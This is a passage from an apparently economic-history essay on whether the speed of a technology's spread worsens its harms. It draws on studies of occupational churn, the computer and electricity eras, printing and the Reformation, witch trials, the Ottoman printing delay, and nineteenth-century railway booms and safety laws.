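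Here $s_{o,t}$ is the share of employment in occupation group $o$ in year $t$. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment and business jobs rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, so these groups added 1.7 and 1.4 percentage points to churn. Because each shift counts in both the group that shrinks and the group that grows, a churn of 10 points means that a net 5 percent of employment moved between groups.

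Churn was highest between 1940 and 1970. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 points, transport jobs fell from 15 to 8 percent as cars replaced railways, and construction, repair, professional and office work all grew. Churn was lowest from 1990 to 2017, when personal computers and the internet were spreading through American homes and offices. It was also higher from 1880 to 1900 than in any decade of the computer era, although Deming and colleagues have no data for 1890 and had to treat those twenty years as one period.

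The 1990s were not turbulent, which suggests that fast spread is not enough to cause disruption. But it was mainly access to computers that spread fast, and the depth of their use in business was still growing when Jovanovic and Rousseau's data end. Some of the internet's effect on jobs may also have come late. Retail sales jobs held steady at about 7.5 percent of employment from 2003 to 2013 and then fell to 5.7 percent by 2023, a loss of 850,000 jobs, while online shopping more than doubled its share of sales. Deming and colleagues find much more churn when they extend the data to 2022, though the pandemic makes it hard to tell how much of the increase came from technology.

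The peak in churn is just as hard to match to a fast-spreading technology. American factories adopted electricity fastest between 1899 and 1919, and its spread had levelled off by about 1929, more than a decade before the most disruptive period began. Either electricity caused the disruption after a long delay, or something else caused much of it.

Major occupations also shrank at similar rates. Farming lost 20 to 25 percent of its share of employment per decade for a century after 1880. Blue-collar production work has lost about 20 percent per decade since 1970. Office and administrative support lost 22 percent between 2012 and 2022, and retail sales about 25 percent in a decade. These declines differed greatly in how many people they affected and how long they lasted, but their rates were too similar to allow much comparison between fast and slow declines.

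### What churn misses

Churn measures changes in the mix of jobs, whether or not they hurt anyone. A farmer who retires and whose children become clerks adds as much to churn as a farmer who goes bankrupt at forty and takes a factory job. Moves within one of the 20 broad groups do not count, so a skilled craftsman who ends up tending a machine in the same group could lose half his pay without affecting the index.

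The index also covers only occupations. Deming and colleagues note that leaving agriculture usually meant moving from the countryside to a town, and that their method does not capture the disruption of the move. It also omits deaths in factories, riots, bank failures and long spells without work. The three decades after 1940 score as more disruptive than the 1930s, even though the Great Depression put far more people out of work. Churn is therefore a poor measure of severity and of how well people coped. It is more useful as a rough guide to how much the labour market had to adjust.

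### Productivity and firms

Jovanovic and Rousseau measure disruption among firms by estimating how much of the stock market's value turns over each year through mergers and companies joining or leaving the exchanges. This turnover was higher during electrification and the computer era than in the decades between them. New companies listed in large numbers between 1895 and 1929 and again after 1977, and in both periods younger firms displaced older ones among the largest companies.

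These results differ from those for occupations. The years from 1940 to 1970 were the most disruptive for occupations but relatively quiet for companies, while the 1990s were quiet for occupations and turbulent for companies. Whether the computer era looks disruptive therefore depends on the measure.

High turnover among companies also does not necessarily mean harm. A merger can close a plant or simply change its owner, and a new listing may create jobs. It is also unclear whether the technologies caused the turnover. If they did, new companies should have been most common in the industries that adopted the technology most heavily. Jovanovic and Rousseau found a slight tendency in that direction for both technologies, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Differences in electricity use accounted for about 3 percent of the variation between industries, and differences in computer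 use for about 1 percent.

Productivity growth was slower early in the electricity and computer eras than in the decades before each. One explanation is that firms spend years learning to use a new technology before it raises their productivity. Early textile mills, for instance, often replaced the steam engine with an electric motor that turned the same shafts, and smaller separate motors became widespread only later. The slowdown was worse in the computer era. The stock market also fell sharply in 1973–74, soon after the first microprocessor, with especially large losses in industries that later invested heavily in computers. Investors had no comparable shock in the early 1890s.

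On these measures, the technology that spread more slowly through business had the worse transition, the opposite of what one would expect if faster spread did more harm. But the productivity slowdown began more than a decade before the microprocessor, and Jovanovic and Rousseau acknowledge that economists disagree about whether computers caused much of it. Two technologies are also too few to establish a pattern.

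### Why workers moved quickly after 1900 and slowly after 1980

*Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) is the most careful study of this kind. It compares how quickly American workers moved into the occupations that new technologies favoured in the forty years after 1900, when electricity and the assembly line transformed manufacturing, and in the forty years after 1980, when computers and communications technology spread.

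They start by measuring how exposed each occupation was to the new technology:

$\text{Exposure}_o = \displaystyle\sum_k \ell_{k,o}\, S_k$

Here $\ell_{k,o}$ is the share of the occupation's workers who were in industry $k$ at the start, and $S_k$ is how important the technology was to that industry. For the earlier period, $S_k$ is 1 for manufacturing industries and 0 for others, so machinists and toolmakers are highly exposed. For the later period, it is the share of the industry's 1997 costs spent on information and communications technology, and the highly exposed occupations include scientists, instructors and managers. Adão and colleagues then use census records of men aged 16 to 64 to estimate how much faster employment and wages grew in more exposed occupations.

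After 1900, employment in the exposed occupations rose quickly, with large gains by 1920. After 1980, it hardly responded for twenty years and then grew slowly. When two occupations were one standard deviation apart in exposure but otherwise typical in the skills they required, the more exposed one grew about 21 percent more over the whole earlier period and about 13 percent more over the whole later one. The margins of error are wide enough that these totals may not really differ, so the difference in timing is better supported.

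Wages followed a different course. In the computer era, relative pay in the exposed occupations rose sharply between 1980 and 1990, and the advantage faded after 2000. The census did not collect income data before 1940, so for the earlier period Adão and colleagues use the average wage in manufacturing relative to other work as a substitute. They find that it rose little between 1900 and 1930.

Wages and employment together help distinguish slow adjustment by workers from slow spread of machines. Pay in occupations that required computer skills jumped in the 1980s, and employment followed about two decades later. Employers apparently wanted far more of these workers than they could find. If computers had simply spread slowly, demand for people who could use them would have grown slowly, and both pay and employment would have risen gradually. In the earlier period, employers found workers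 quickly, so they did not have to raise pay much.

Young people accounted for most of the difference. After 1900, workers of all ages moved into growing factory occupations, and the response of those under 30 was only 21 percent larger than that of older workers. In the computer era, it was 124 percent larger, and older workers barely moved into the growing occupations. Because people age out of the younger group over forty years, Adão and colleagues also followed each generation separately. They again found that new generations accounted for the growth of computer-intensive occupations, while workers of every generation had moved into manufacturing. In recent data, computer-intensive occupations grew faster among the young than among the old in all 17 developed countries they examined.

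### Skill specificity

Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to skill specificity, meaning how far the skills a new technology rewards differ from those existing workers have. To measure it, they describe each occupation by its mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks and calculate the distance between two occupations as

$D_{o,o'} = \displaystyle\sum_v x_{o,v} \ln \frac{x_{o,v}}{x_{o',v}}$

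where $x_{o,v}$ is the weight of task type $v$ in occupation $o$. To take an invented example, suppose a machinist's work is 40 percent manual, 50 percent routine and 10 percent cognitive, and a farm labourer's is 60, 30 and 10 percent. The distance between them is about 0.09. If a manager's work is 10 percent manual, 20 percent routine and 70 percent cognitive, and a filing clerk's is 10, 70 and 20 percent, the distance is about 0.63. The farm labourer could become a machinist much more easily than the clerk could become a manager.

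The occupations that benefited from computers differed more from other jobs in their tasks than those that had benefited from manufacturing. In the computer era, exposed occupations with especially unusual tasks also gained less employment and more pay than other exposed occupations, as one would expect if few outsiders could do the work. The equivalent employment estimate for the period after 1900 is in the same direction but too imprecise to be much use. Adão and colleagues had no detailed task data for 1900, so they used late twentieth-century descriptions and assumed that occupations that were unusually cognitive in 1980 had also been so in 1900.

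Adão and colleagues' explanation is more convincing because other obstacles to changing jobs were probably worse in 1900. Taking factory work often meant leaving the countryside for a city, job searches were harder, and workers had less insurance against a period without wages. Workers still changed jobs quickly. People may have been more willing to change occupation in 1900 for some other reason, which Adão and colleagues consider unlikely but cannot entirely rule out.

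They then built a model of successive generations of workers. For the computer era, they set existing workers' short-run response to higher pay at zero, and the model reproduced the early rise in pay and the late rise in employment. Making workers more responsive was the only change needed to reproduce the pattern after 1900. In the model, specific skills delay a technology's benefits and shift more of them to later generations. The loss from the slow transition would be a third smaller if a 1 percent rise in relative pay attracted 3 percent more labour from existing workers.

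These findings support the possibility that difficult adjustment slows a technology's spread. Computers increased demand for skills that few existing workers had, which raised those workers' pay and left employers short of staff. A firm without anyone to run a new system has less reason to buy it, so the shortage could have slowed the spread of computers through business, which Jovanovic and Rousseau found was slower than that of electricity. This link between scarce workers and slow adoption is an inference, because Adão and colleagues measured how workers moved, not how quickly firms bought computers. Someone who compared the two technologies without considering skills might conclude that slow spread was harmful, because the slower technology brought the wider pay gap.

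The results do not show that speed is harmless. Demand for computer skills rose within a decade, while the supply took a generation, which is the kind of mismatch Polanyi had in mind. Computers spread more slowly than electricity but may still have spread too fast for the workers of 1980. A slower rise in demand might have narrowed the pay gap by giving new generations time to train. A widening pay gap is also not necessarily transition harm. Managers and scientists gained relative to other workers, whose own pay may have fallen or only risen more slowly.

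### Few cases and unequal technologies

All these comparisons rest on very few cases. Adão and colleagues compare two transitions, and Jovanovic and Rousseau compare nearly the same two. Deming and colleagues have thirteen periods, but long declines, such as that of farming, span most of them, so they amount to far fewer than thirteen independent tests.

The technologies were not equally powerful either. Jovanovic and Rousseau conclude that electricity reached more of the economy, while computers improved much faster and came with a larger surge in patents. None of these studies estimates how many people each technology eventually displaced, so the calm of the 1990s may be weak evidence about whether speed is dangerous. Computers may have been going to displace relatively few people, or much of the disruption may have come after the period these studies cover.

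Wars and migration also affected work in these decades. The years from 1900 to 1940 included the First World War, mass immigration from Europe and the Great Depression, and the high churn after 1940 coincided with the Second World War and the entry of millions of women into paid work. Deming and colleagues acknowledge several of these changes but do not try to separate their effects from technology's. Adão and colleagues get similar results when they measure exposure by an industry's use of electricity, and when they leave out immigrants, but they study only men.

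They also point out that their conclusions hold as long as demand for factory workers rose, whatever the cause. This reasonably defends their argument about skills, which concerns how workers respond to demand from any source. But it doesn't help answer the question about speed, because orders for shells in 1917 could have drawn workers into machine shops as quickly as electric motors did.

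## Printing in Europe and the Ottoman Empire

A technology that reached hundreds of towns at different dates allows hundreds of comparisons, while comparing whole technologies allows only a handful. Printing is one of the oldest technologies that economists have studied this way. Johannes Gutenberg set up Europe's first press with movable type in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, about 200 of more than 1,000 historic cities had a press, according to Dittmar's *Information technology and economic change*. The Reformation, the wars of religion and the great witch hunts followed, so printing looks like strong evidence that fast spread does harm.

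Rapid expansion hurt the printers themselves. *Print and the Reformation* describes how the industry grew out of curiosity and enthusiasm, with little business planning. Printers produced too many copies of the same few texts and ran out of money, and the trade retreated to the major commercial cities, where publishers could find investors. Fourie recounts in *What is an Incunabulum?* that Gutenberg lost his own workshop to a creditor.

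Printing threatened scribes more. In the 1480s a good scribe charged one florin to copy 20 pages, while the Ripoli press paid three florins to set 20 pages of Plato in type and then printed almost 1,000 copies (Dittmar and Seabold, 2017, *New Media and Market Structure*). Typesetting therefore cost about 0.003 florins per copy, before paper and presswork. How much scribes lost is unclear. The pay records that Dittmar and Seabold summarise for the LSE cover Italian professors, not scribes, and the professors' salaries rose sharply after printing arrived.

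### Presses and the Reformation

Martin Luther attacked abuses in the Catholic Church in October 1517, and by 1520 his 30 publications had sold more than 300,000 copies. Reformers relied on pamphlets of about eight pages, which were cheap, easy to hide and suitable for reading aloud. Books were expensive to transport, so a popular work usually spread when a printer in another town reprinted it. People in a town with a press could therefore get Luther's arguments more easily.

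In *Printing and Protestants*, Jared Rubin (2012) tested whether cities with a printing press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. His sample covers cities in central and western Europe known to have been inhabited by that year. For each, he recorded whether it had a press by then and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600.

In the raw data, cities with presses were less likely to become Protestant. Printers preferred large cities and the seats of bishops, because the Church was one of their best customers, and those places were also slower to leave it. Rubin therefore needed a reason for some cities to have presses that had nothing to do with their religious leanings. He used distance from Mainz. The alloys for casting type remained a secret among Gutenberg's associates and apprentices, who carried the craft outward from the city, so nearby towns tended to get presses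 first. The method has two steps:

$\text{Press}_i = \alpha_2 + \beta_2 D_i + \gamma_2 X_i + \varepsilon_i$

$\Pr(\text{Protestant}_i) = \Phi(\alpha_3 + \beta_3 \widehat{\text{Press}}_i + \gamma_3 X_i)$

Here $D_i$ is city $i$'s distance from Mainz, and $X_i$ stands for its other characteristics, such as population, a bishop or university, and distance from Wittenberg and Zurich, the early centres of the Reformation. The first equation predicts whether a city had a press. The second uses that prediction, $\widehat{\text{Press}}_i$, instead of whether the city actually had one, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability.

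| Year | Effect of a press, allowing for other characteristics | Effect of a press, using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | no clear effect | 52.1 points |
| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

By the second method, a press made a city 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530. In the version published in 2014, Rubin gives an effect of at least 29 points for 1600.

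The two methods give very different estimates, and the larger one rests on the assumption that distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing. Rubin found that this distance did not predict whether a city had a bishop or governed itself, which supports the assumption. But his results were weaker in an alternative statistical model, and the estimate for 1600 became negative, though indistinguishable from zero. The evidence that presses helped the Reformation at the start is therefore better than the evidence that their effect lasted.

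The estimates also come mostly from the Holy Roman Empire, a group of German and neighbouring territories whose cities differed in religion. They exclude Italy because all its cities remained Catholic, even though Venice was Europe's leading printing centre. Presses seem to have helped Protestants where local politics left the outcome open, and much less elsewhere. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, also question whether the German pattern applies to other countries.

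Printing was in use across most of western Europe by 1480, so presses had been in many of these cities for a generation when Luther began to publish. The cities were adjusting to a new use of a familiar machine. In his main comparison, Rubin treats a city that got its press in 1470 the same as one that got it in 1499. His results were broadly similar when he counted only presses set up by 1480 or 1490, but those cutoffs still measure how early printing arrived, not how quickly its use then grew.

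### Cities with several printers

About 40 percent of printing cities had only one firm. The economists Dittmar and Seabold examined whether having more firms mattered. Printers in the same city often agreed not to compete, and these agreements tended to collapse when one of them died. In 1480, for instance, the two largest printers in Venice formed a syndicate. Both died within a year, and the syndicate dissolved. New firms usually entered a city soon after a printer's death, so Dittmar and Seabold could use these deaths as a largely random source of extra competition.

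The exact figures in Dittmar and Seabold's preliminary 2017 draft are provisional. Among 191 German-speaking cities, those with at least two printing firms in the decade before the Reformation produced about 265 more Protestant publications between 1518 and 1554 than comparable cities in the same area with only one. Using printers' deaths, Dittmar and Seabold estimated that one extra firm raised a city's chance of passing various levels of Protestant output by 13 to 18 percentage points. Extra firms also raised Catholic output in most of these estimates, so competition may have increased religious argument on both sides. *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019), the later version, also uses printers' deaths to confirm that competition affected what printers published.

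Cities that printed more Protestant works in 1518–1521 were more likely to pass Reformation laws by 1554. In the draft, a one-standard-deviation increase in output was associated with an increase of 6 to 9 percentage points in that probability.

This research comes closer to measuring speed than Rubin's does. The estimates based on deaths control for the number of firms a city had ten years earlier, so they pick up recent increases. But a city that had just gained printers also had more of them when Luther's works appeared, so the method can't separate the effect of a sudden increase from the effect of having more printers, which is closer to depth of use.

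### Growth in printing cities

Presses also brought benefits that a slower spread would have delayed. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, found that cities with presses before 1500 grew 60 percent faster over the next century than otherwise similar cities. The cities with presses had not been growing faster beforehand, and Dittmar too used distance from Mainz to check that printers had not just picked cities that were already likely to grow.

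He attributes much of the gain to commercial skills. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was written for young people going into trade, and hundreds of manuals on calculation, bookkeeping and business practice followed. Dittmar and Seabold found that each extra manual was associated with 0.7 to 2.5 percent more population growth over the sixteenth century, when the average city grew by 30 percent. Other kinds of printing were not reliably associated with growth.

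These gains were partly local. Deaths exceeded births in the cities of this period, so cities grew by attracting migrants, and other places may have lost some of what printing cities gained. The economic historian Gregory Clark judged printing's effect on the whole economy too small to measure. Even so, the growth figures show no sign that getting presses early led to economic decline.

### Was religious war a cost of printing?

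The outcome Rubin measures is a change of religion, which is not in itself a harm. Many people regard the Reformation as a gain, and some of its effects are easy to defend on secular grounds. The new city laws established public schools and expanded welfare. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran find that the Reformation did much to promote the use of everyday languages in print and education. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2017) documents a massive shift of resources from religious to secular purposes.

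The killing that accompanied the Reformation was a harm, whatever one thinks of the Reformation itself. The Spanish Habsburgs burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555, and France and the Low Countries fought long wars in which religion played a large part. If presses helped the Reformation succeed, they probably contributed to some of this violence.

How much they contributed is very uncertain, because the conflict had other causes. Princes and town councils wanted Church property and freedom from Church authority. The Dutch were also rebelling against Spanish rule. The Ottoman advance into central Europe led the pope and the emperor to make concessions to the reformers, which gave the movement time to grow. Bohemia had fought a religious war for some fifteen years after 1419, before Europe had a printing press. That war followed the burning of the reformer Jan Hus, whose complaints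 against the Church resembled Luther's.

None of the town-level studies measures deaths, so they cannot show whether printing made religious conflict bloodier. Luther's pamphlets plausibly spread faster than the Church could respond, and with fewer presses the Church might have suppressed him. Suppressing him could have prevented a century of wars, postponed them, or left Europe with more persecution and less open fighting. Whether that would have been better depends heavily on how one values the Reformation.

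### Witch-hunting manuals

The witch trials are a clearer case of harm. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Belief in witches was much older, but in the fifteenth century some theologians began to describe witches as members of a conspiracy with the devil. In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, published the *Malleus maleficarum*, which combined this theory with instructions for investigating, torturing and convicting suspects. It was the first printed guide for witch hunters, and in it Kramer urged ordinary magistrates to hold the trials.

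A team of sociologists tested whether the *Malleus* helped witch trials spread. They assembled records for 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire, about a quarter of which held at least one trial. They also located 28 editions of the book from nine printing cities. For each year from 1400 to 1650, they estimated the odds that a city would hold its first trial, allowing for earlier trials nearby, trade links, religious battles, weather and local government.

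An increase in the number of editions over the previous ten years, from the average of 1.09 to 2.82, raised the odds of a first trial by about 30 percent. The effect is modest because trials were rare. A city with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a first trial in a given year would have had a chance of about 1.3 in 1,000. Cities also tended to start trials after their neighbours did. Well-connected trading cities were more likely to start them, but bad weather made no difference.

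The link to printing is weaker than it first appears. Cities near a place that printed the *Malleus* were no more likely to hold trials than distant ones. The result depends on the total number of recent editions, which was the same for every city in any given year, so anything else that rose and fell at similar times could have produced it. Printers may also have been meeting demand from people who already wanted to hunt witches. The sociologists think this unlikely, since only five of the nine printing cities held trials, and three of those five held none after 1489. Direct evidence from particular places is better. Nuremberg's council consulted the book in 1489, and the authorities in Trier used it to justify trials in the early 1580s.

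Many of the largest witch persecutions came late. Those in Trier ran from 1581 to 1593, and those in Würzburg and Bamberg from the mid-1620s to the early 1630s, roughly 130 to 180 years after Gutenberg's press and a century or more after the *Malleus*. Speed alone is hard to square with this timing. If the harm had come from printing spreading faster than the law could adapt, it should have been worst in the first decades and then eased as courts learned to deal with the new books. Instead, the law changed in ways that made persecution easier. The imperial criminal code of 1532 made harmful magic a capital crime, and a class of specialist witch-hunting officials emerged. The extra time allowed the harm to build up, so slowing the press's spread from fifty years to a hundred might not have saved many of the victims.

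### The Ottoman delay

The Ottoman Empire is the usual example of a society that held printing back. By the traditional account, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in Arabic script in 1485 and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Ottoman Turkish used that script, so the restriction fell mainly on Muslim readers. Other communities could print in their own alphabets, and Jewish printers were working in Constantinople by about 1493, Armenians from 1567 and Greeks from 1627. In 1727 Ahmed III finally permitted İbrahim Müteferrika to print in Turkish, though not religious works. Müteferrika's press produced 17 titles by the early 1740s, and printing in Turkish did not become common until the nineteenth century.

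The economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin (2012) attribute the delay to the sultans' dependence on religious scholars. The scholars told Muslims that the sultan's rule was legitimate, which made it cheaper to govern and collect taxes. Their influence rested partly on their control of religious learning, which cheap books would have weakened. The Ottomans quickly adopted gunpowder, which did not threaten that influence. In this account, the sultans allowed printing once they had other sources of legitimacy. Printing threatened European rulers less because they already depended less on the Church.

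Historians disagree about whether there was a firm ban. Kathryn Schwartz (2017) argues that the evidence for the two decrees is weak and comes largely from later European writers. In 1588 Murad III issued a decree protecting merchants who imported printed books in Arabic, which is hard to reconcile with general hostility to print. Ottoman readers may have been content with manuscripts, and Arabic script was expensive to cast in type because its letters join.

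Either explanation makes the empire a poor test of whether speed predicts harm. If the sultans held printing back because it threatened their authority, it was delayed where it would have been unusually disruptive. If demand was low, that would also have limited printing's effects, good or bad.

The delay did not bring religious peace. Selim I persecuted the Kızılbaş, Anatolian followers of the Shia shah of Iran, around 1514, and large revolts broke out in Anatolia around 1600, both without Turkish presses. The empire's Sunni Muslims avoided a split like the one between Catholics and Protestants, but it is impossible to say whether earlier printing would have caused one. The harm from the delay is easier to identify, because for more than two centuries Turkish readers went without the cheap manuals and schoolbooks that seem to have helped European cities grow.

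Müteferrika's press caused no upheaval comparable to the Reformation when it opened, but its 17 titles on secular subjects were unlikely to cause one. Polanyi's argument for slowing a change assumes that people use the extra time to adjust. Ottoman Muslims had little experience of printing in their own language before 1727, so their case is mainly an example of a long delay before adoption and provides little evidence about the gradual spread he had in mind.

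## Railroads

Historians can track the growth of railways much more closely than that of printing, because companies and governments recorded the miles of line open each year. Companies built in bursts, so researchers can use these records to ask whether the harm was worse when building was faster, although few have framed the question that way.

### The Railway Mania

Britain built much of its network in one of these bursts. Railway share prices more than doubled between 1843 and the autumn of 1845. At the height of the boom, Parliament passed about 272 railway acts and promoters proposed 9,500 miles of new line, according to the investors' magazine Property Chronicle. The country had about 2,500 miles open in 1845.

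| Year | Miles open | Cost of building a mile | Yearly revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,536 | £35,000 | £3,470 |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £31,700 | £2,870 |
| 1849 | 5,996 | £35,200 | £2,100 |
| 1851 | 6,890 | £35,100 | £2,220 |

The network grew by about 170 percent in six years, but its revenue grew by about 74 percent. Before running expenses, a mile of line brought in about 10 percent of its building cost in 1845 and about 6 percent in 1851. Railway shares had lost roughly two-thirds of their peak value by 1850.

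Speed probably made these losses worse. Promoters had overestimated the new lines' revenue and underestimated their cost. Because a line took several years to build, investors committed money to hundreds of schemes before the first ones had opened and their low earnings were known. If Parliament had authorised the same lines over twenty years, poor results on the early ones might have discouraged investors from funding the rest. But some lines ran where there was too little traffic and would have lost money at any speed.

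The managers and investors may not have been foolish. In *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (2015), Campbell and Turner argue that established companies promoted new routes to defend their positions, and that failing to expand while competitors did might have cost their shareholders even more. Their earlier paper, *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (2012), disputes the popular picture of amateurs losing their savings. If both arguments are right, sensible managers and experienced investors together produced a bad result. Levy Yeyati's model describes a similar problem, in which each firm ignores the harm its haste does to others.

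A commercial and banking crisis followed in 1847, when railway investment reached £44 million. Railway companies were calling on shareholders for further instalments, which drew money out of other trades. But Britain was also paying for large food imports after bad harvests, and a sudden fall in grain prices ruined many merchants. Economic historians disagree about how much of the crisis to blame on the railways. Perez expects a financial bubble in every technological revolution, but the amount of damage seems to depend on what other problems the economy has at the time.

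### The panics of 1873 and 1893

The American network grew from about 39,000 miles in 1867 to about 70,000 in 1873. Companies borrowed much of the money for the new lines and laid many of them through country with few customers. In September 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it could not sell enough bonds to finance the Northern Pacific railroad's construction across the northern plains. Other banks and brokers failed within days, and a long depression followed. Railroads opened more than 7,000 miles of line in 1871 but fewer than 2,000 in 1875, so many tracklayers and ironworkers lost their jobs.

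Some historians blame the crisis mainly on overbuilding. Others start with the Vienna stock market crash of May 1873, after which European investors became reluctant to buy American bonds, and with the shortage of cash that American banks faced every autumn when farmers sold their harvest. Fast building did harm under either explanation. Companies that had grown slowly out of their own earnings would have had less debt to refinance when lenders withdrew, and fewer people employed on work that could stop suddenly.

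The panic of 1893 fits the speed argument less well. The Philadelphia and Reading Railroad failed that February, and by the middle of 1894 companies owning about a quarter of the country's mileage were bankrupt. But railroad building had peaked in 1887, at nearly 13,000 miles, and had fallen to about 3,000 miles a year before the panic. Many economic historians give more weight to the fear that the United States would abandon the gold standard. Debts from the 1880s left the railroads weak, but the building boom had ended six years earlier, so it probably didn't trigger the panic.

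Bankruptcy does not prove that the money was wasted, as the Independent Institute, an American think tank, points out about the transcontinental lines. Returns on capital were falling in the late nineteenth century, especially in Europe, and the institute cites research by Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts, who found that British investors did well to choose foreign railways over British ones. The owners of a bankrupt line might have earned no more elsewhere. This argument does not address the harm to workers, such as the tracklayers who lost their jobs in 1873.

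### Death rates in Britain and America

Railroads also killed people directly. *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, by the economic historian Mark Aldrich, compares deaths among British and American railroad workers, including trainmen, the crews who worked on moving trains.

| Deaths per 1,000 workers a year | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All British railway workers | 1.14 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
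| All American railroad workers | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.50 |
| British trainmen | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| American trainmen | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

An American trainman was twice as likely as a British one to die at work in 1889, and more than three times as likely in 1901. Aldrich attributes the difference to America's long distances, thin traffic and high wages, which led companies to save on both track and staff. They built lines poorly and installed few signals, which caused collisions and derailments. They also carried mostly freight, which was more dangerous to handle than passengers. The cost-cutting measures included light iron rails, cast-iron wheels and single tracks that trains used in both directions, according to Williams-Searle's review of Aldrich's book *Death Rode the Rails*.

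Other writers put more emphasis on haste. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), a history for the government agency that regulates railroad safety, describes building at a "frantic pace" after the Civil War, with safety often coming second to profit and expansion. The popular history blog Notes From The Frontier argues that federal policy encouraged this, because the government gave companies land and loans only as they completed each stretch of track. A company that built a sturdier line would have waited longer for the land and loans.

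The effects of cheap construction and hasty construction are hard to separate, since a company that spends less on each mile can build more miles in a year. The timing of deaths suggests that haste was not the main problem. In 1907, twenty years after building peaked, railroads killed nearly 12,000 people and were the country's largest cause of violent death, according to Woodslane's *Death Rode the Rails*, a publisher's summary of Aldrich's book. Traffic had grown enormously by then. But a badly built bridge stays dangerous for years, so earlier haste may still have caused some of those deaths.

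Passengers were much safer than trainmen. In the early 1870s British railways killed about one passenger for every 11 million they carried, counting only accidents passengers could not have prevented. *Railway Accidents*, an American account from the early 1900s, gives one death for every 1.96 million passengers. The American count seems to include deaths from all causes, which would make the real difference smaller. In 1907 American railroads killed 22 passengers per billion passenger-miles, a figure the Engineering Ethics Blog (2020) takes from Aldrich. At that rate, someone who travelled 10,000 miles by train in a year had about a 1 in 4,500 chance of being killed.

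British rail passengers were about five times as likely to die per journey in 1847–49, when the Railway Mania lines were opening, as in 1878. Fast building may have contributed to the danger, but railways were also a younger technology in the 1840s, with poorer brakes and signals.

A slower spread would have left more people travelling by stagecoach, which was no safer. According to one estimate from about 1879, train accidents in Massachusetts killed and injured fewer people each year than coach accidents had fifty years earlier, although far more people now travelled. But train accidents accounted for only a small part of the railroads' toll. *Prevention of Railroad Accidents* (McChord, 1913) reported that American railroads killed 163,171 people between 1890 and 1909, and that 86,733 of them were trespassers, many of them walking along the track. McChord, a member of the Interstate Commerce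 Commission, the federal railroad regulator, wanted the United States to forbid walking on the tracks, as European countries did. Enforcement could be unpopular. When companies near Boston had a few trespassers fined in the 1870s, people put obstructions in front of night trains.

### Brakes, couplers and the law of 1893

Two of the most dangerous jobs on an American freight train were joining the cars and stopping them. To join two cars, a worker stood between them as they came together, guided a metal link into a socket and dropped in a pin. To stop the train, brakemen climbed along the roofs and turned a brake wheel on each car, in all weather. McDonald notes that employers judged a trainman's experience by how many fingers he had lost.

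By the late 1880s engineers had solutions to both problems. Around 1887 George Westinghouse adapted his air brake, which the driver controlled from the locomotive, to work on long freight trains. Ely Janney had developed a coupler that locked automatically when two cars met. Some states passed laws requiring automatic couplers, but McChord thought these laws made matters worse. States favoured different designs, but cars from all over the country had to join up in the same train.

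The Interstate Commerce Commission published its first accident statistics in 1889–90. Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in 1893, giving railroads until January 1898 to fit power brakes and automatic couplers. The commission extended the deadline twice, so the law took full effect only in August 1900.

McDonald's figures show how the risk of dying while coupling cars changed:

| Year | Trainmen | Coupling deaths | Deaths per 1,000 trainmen |
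|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 1.73 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 1.13 |
| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 0.98 |
| 1902 | 225,422 | 141 | 0.63 |
| 1907 | 317,808 | 272 | 0.86 |

The largest fall came in the first year, before any company had to comply. A severe depression had reduced traffic, and some railroads were already installing the equipment because it saved money. The law deserves more credit for the fall between 1900 and 1902. McChord found that coupling deaths among all employees fell from 433 in 1893 to 209 in 1911, although the number of cars and locomotives nearly doubled.

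Trainmen's overall risk fell much less. The death rate from causes other than coupling and braking rose from about 2.8 per thousand in 1895 to 4.5 in 1901, by subtraction from Aldrich's figures. One trainman in 115 died at work in 1893, and about a decade later the rate was still one in 123, according to *Railway Accidents*. Better couplers could not prevent the many collisions that McChord attributed to human error, such as a dispatcher sending the wrong order or a driver missing a signal.

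Railroads were slow to protect workers in large part because a worker's death cost them little. Around 1900, only about half of the families of workers killed on the job received any compensation, and the average payment was about half a year's wages. In 1908 Congress made it easier for railroad workers to sue, and the typical cost of a death to the company rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000. Aldrich reports that death rates among railroad employees declined steadily after 1910. Williams-Searle adds that companies often improved passenger safety voluntarily when legislators threatened to act, but paid less attention to accidents that killed one worker at a time.

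Coupling accidents are the clearest example among railroad harms of protection lagging behind use. Americans had been running trains for about sixty years when Congress acted, and automatic couplers did not become compulsory for another seven. If the network had grown more slowly, fewer men would have worked between the cars before automatic couplers existed, so rapid growth did cause some deaths. But most of the delay after 1887 occurred because accidents cost the railroads little, standards conflicted and deadlines were extended. Slower building would not have fixed any of these problems, and Congress might have acted even later if fewer deaths had been reported.

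### Separatists in Europe and social movements in Sweden

Railroads also made it easier for people to organise, and two studies measure the political results. Both compare places before and after they gained better access to a railway, using versions of the same equation:

$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta A_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$

Here $Y_{it}$ is the political outcome in place $i$ in year $t$, and $A_{it}$ is the place's access to the railway. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for lasting differences between places, $\gamma_t$ for changes that affect every place in the same year, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient of interest is $\beta$, the effect of access.

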